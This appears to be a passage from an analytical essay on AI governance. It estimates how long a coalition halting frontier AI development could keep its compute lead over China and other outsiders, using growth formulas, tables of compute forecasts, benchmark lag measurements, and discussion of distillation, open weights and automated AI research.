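The evidence for the second reason comes mostly from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. In Epoch AI's account of the results, a modern transformer was about six times as efficient in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. This would help the coalition, because an outsider that couldn't increase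 the size of its training runs would gain less from each new method. But the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure for 10²³ is an extrapolation to runs about 100,000 times larger. Chinese developers also already train at scales where they get most of the transformer's benefit.

The outsider's *g* is the growth in its chips multiplied by the improvement in its methods. The table shows how many months the outsider would need to overcome a tenfold disadvantage after the coalition halted.

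| Growth in the outsider's chips | Methods improve 2× a year | 3× | 10× | 20× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 months | 25 | 12 | 9 |
| 2× a year | 20 | 15 | 9 | 7 |
| 5× a year | 12 | 10 | 7 | 6 |

Chip controls affect the table's rows, and they matter much more if methods improve slowly. Stopping fivefold chip growth would gain the coalition 28 months if methods improve twofold, but only three months if they improve twentyfold. The coalition would therefore learn more about its prospects from better evidence about methods than from another estimate of Huawei's output.

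### Distillation and published weights

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is one of the least compute-intensive ways to catch up. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. DistilBERT was much simpler than today's models, so the same saving is unlikely at the frontier. But if distillation saved even three-quarters of the compute, it would reduce a tenfold compute disadvantage to 2.5-fold.

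Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of distilling American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It also says they use American models to speed up their own research. Anthropic sells the models and wants such distillation outlawed, but OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints. Anthropic adds that distillation takes compute, so chip controls and limits on access to models should reinforce each other.

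A distilled model is normally no better than the model it learned from. Distillation can therefore bring an outsider up to the coalition's level quickly, but it helps much less with going further. A coalition that halted but kept selling its best models would help outsiders reach the level where it stopped.

If a company in any country published the weights of a forbidden model, the coalition would immediately lose its leverage over who could have it. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI reported in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, up from three months in October 2025. So if the coalition halted at a capability that one of its companies already sold, and open-weight developers kept up their recent pace, anyone could download an equivalent within about four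 months.

A coalition with ten times as many chips as an outsider could still run ten times as many copies of an AI system, for research or for defence against cyberattacks, but that would not prevent accidents with the outsider's copies.

### How far behind China is

Some of the most quoted measurements make the gap between American and Chinese models look small. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence measured 9% in May and 6% in June. By October the figure was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-owned China Daily.

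Percentages like these are hard to interpret when models answer nearly every question correctly. A model that scores 94% is only three points behind one that scores 97%, but it fails twice as often. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a clearer example. On one set of school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. But on an unpublished test that required models to rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%.

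Measuring the gap in time avoids this problem. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. In April, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the answer, but Epoch AI, which has no such stake, found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range from four to fourteen.

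The choice of method can easily change these figures by several months. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that new models arrive at irregular intervals. Suppose American models score 100 in January and 110 in May, and a Chinese model scores 105 in July. The lag is six months if measured from the January model, which the Chinese model has passed, and two months if measured from the May model, which it hasn't. A line fitted through the American scores would put the lag at about four months.

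The size of the American lead also depends on the task. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in a test of building web pages, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said it had "all but erased" the American lead. But British and American government testers found it significantly worse than the best models at cyberattacks, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A coalition worried about autonomous agents that break into computers should give more weight to the cyberattack result.

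The lag may now be growing. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts it at up to nine months. According to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may not do so until the first quarter of 2027 or later, and Moonshot's Kimi K4 may not arrive until the middle of that year. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) attributes the delays to the new limits on overseas data centres and tighter blocks on distillation by OpenAI and Anthropic. The data-centre rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can explain little of GLM-5.5's original delay, though it could explain more of the later delays.

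### Why seven months can hide a tenfold gap

A lag of seven months seems far too short for a country with perhaps a tenth of its rival's computing power. The formula helps to explain it. When both sides are growing at the same rate, the follower's lag is ln *R* divided by the logarithm of the leader's annual growth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If methods also improve tenfold, as Epoch AI guesses, the leader's effective compute grows fiftyfold. A follower with a tenth as much is then

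ln 10 / ln 50 ≈ 0.59 years

behind, or seven months. The exact match with Epoch AI's average is partly luck, given how uncertain the inputs are.

Today's lag is also a poor guide to how long a halt could last, because once the leader stops, the gap closes at the follower's rate of growth. If China kept growing fiftyfold a year, it would close a tenfold gap in seven months, near the six months that Scher and colleagues expect. If the coalition stopped the growth in China's chips and methods improved only threefold a year, closing that gap would take 25 months.

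Seven months represents a larger difference in ability when the frontier moves faster. Since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Seven months of progress is about 8 points at the faster rate and 3.5 at the slower one. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models' four-month lag in early 2026 amounted to 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Gaining 8 points would take almost seven months at 14 points a year, so the frontier was apparently moving faster than its recent trend.

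If AI sped up research so much that the leader's effective compute grew 2,500-fold a year instead of 50-fold, a follower could stay seven months behind while its disadvantage in effective compute grew from tenfold to a hundredfold. News reports would still put the gap at seven months, and governments that track the gap only in months would miss most of the change.

### Forecasts of the compute gap

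The main published forecasts of the compute gap end well before 2030. McGuire's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia ends in 2027, and Epoch AI's estimate of what Huawei could make with Chinese memory ends in 2028. The next table converts these and other forecasts into values of *R* and shows how long a halt would last at three rates of growth.

| Forecast | *R* | *g* = 2 | *g* = 4 | *g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
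| Institute for Progress, 2026, with smuggling and direct sales of better chips | 2 | 1.0 years | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Institute for Progress, 2026, with smuggling at its usual rate | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Study cited by Anthropic, if controls tighten | 11 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Institute for Progress, 2026, with no smuggling | 31 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| McGuire, high case for Huawei, 2027 | 50 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
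| Epoch AI, Chinese memory only, 2028 | 100 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The last two rows probably overstate the coalition's advantage. They compare one year's production at two companies, but China also has several years of imported and smuggled chips and can use computing power abroad. Nvidia also sells to many countries, so not all its output goes to the coalition's AI developers. The Institute for Progress compares countries instead, but counts only the compute they would add in 2026.

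Small differences in growth would produce very different gaps by 2030. Suppose the United States has ten times China's compute at the end of 2026. If American compute then triples every year while China's doubles, the gap grows to about fiftyfold by the end of 2030, but if the growth rates are reversed, it shrinks to about twofold. China is starting from a small base, so it could plausibly grow faster if CXMT fixes its memory yields or the Shenzhen EUV machine works on schedule.

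Anthropic's forecast of a 12- to 24-month lead over China by 2028 assumes that American developers keep going and Washington tightens its controls, so it describes the gap while both sides are still advancing. If a coalition halted in 2028 with that lead, China could take more or less than 24 months to catch up, depending on what happened to its growth afterwards.

### AI that does AI research

AI systems increasingly help design their successors. Whether this lengthens the coalition's lead depends mostly on whether the coalition keeps using AI this way.

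If the coalition develops AI systems that can do AI research, its chips should give it a greater advantage. Anthropic argues that a developer with more compute can run more experiments and find better algorithms, turning its advantage in chips into an advantage in methods. Such systems run on chips, so a country with ten times as many chips could run roughly ten times as many AI researchers. If the coalition also kept these systems private, outsiders could not use them.

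A halt would reverse the effect, because the coalition would stop using its AI researchers to improve capabilities while the outsider kept using whatever it had. If automation raised the outsider's *g* from 4 to 16, the time to overcome a tenfold gap would fall from 20 months to ten. For this reason, Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a system that can do much of AI research. Otherwise the treaty would have to control how people use existing models as well as which new ones they train, which would require much more intrusive inspections.

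How far research could speed up without more chips is unclear. In the standard model, progress keeps accelerating if doubling total research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the methods. Published estimates of this return fall both above and below that threshold. Epoch AI's essay argues that they may be too low, because many assume that methods have been improving only threefold a year. They may also be too high, because some past improvement came from running a few good ideas at larger scale, which AI researchers couldn't repeat without more chips. The author thinks a runaway acceleration is less likely than before but still gives about a 15% chance to a hundred-thousandfold improvement in methods within a year.

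At that rate even a hundredfold advantage would last less than five months. The scale argument suggests that withholding chips might also slow an outsider's automated research, but this is less likely if the outsider can make progress mainly through better data.

### Time gained and time needed

In the calculations, a tenfold advantage lasts from six months to a little over three years. One to two years seems a reasonable central range if the coalition tightens its controls before it halts, because China's chip supply would still grow somewhat and methods probably improve at least threefold a year. A government willing to commandeer its companies' chips could close the gap sooner.

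That may be enough for the late pause for safety research that Greenblatt and his co-author describe. It could also give governments time to set up inspections, if they had already prepared them. Mandatory tests use so little of the lead that their usefulness hardly depends on these figures.

Plan A's pause of about ten years is far beyond the range. To keep a tenfold advantage for a decade, the coalition would have to hold *g* down to 10^(1/10), or about 1.26. The outsider's chips and methods together could then improve by only 26% a year, which is slower than even the lowest common estimates for methods alone. Scher and colleagues think a halt of decades may be necessary. That would require still slower growth, and China would have to help slow it.

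A state outside the coalition also knows that the coalition's leverage is temporary. If Beijing expects to need the coalition's chips for only two more years, it has little reason to accept permanent limits in exchange. It might accept limits for those two years and keep building its own factories. The coalition's bargaining position is therefore strongest at the start, and if it delays for long, it will have to offer more.

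The leverage would last much longer against countries other than the United States and China. If those two halted together and the next country had a thousandth of their effective compute, it would need about ten years to catch up at *g* = 2 and five at *g* = 4. The MIRI Technical Governance Team similarly expects that a rogue state with few chips would need many years of research to cancel the coalition's advantage. That coalition includes China, whose chips, researchers and factories would otherwise be the main reason for the leverage to end sooner.
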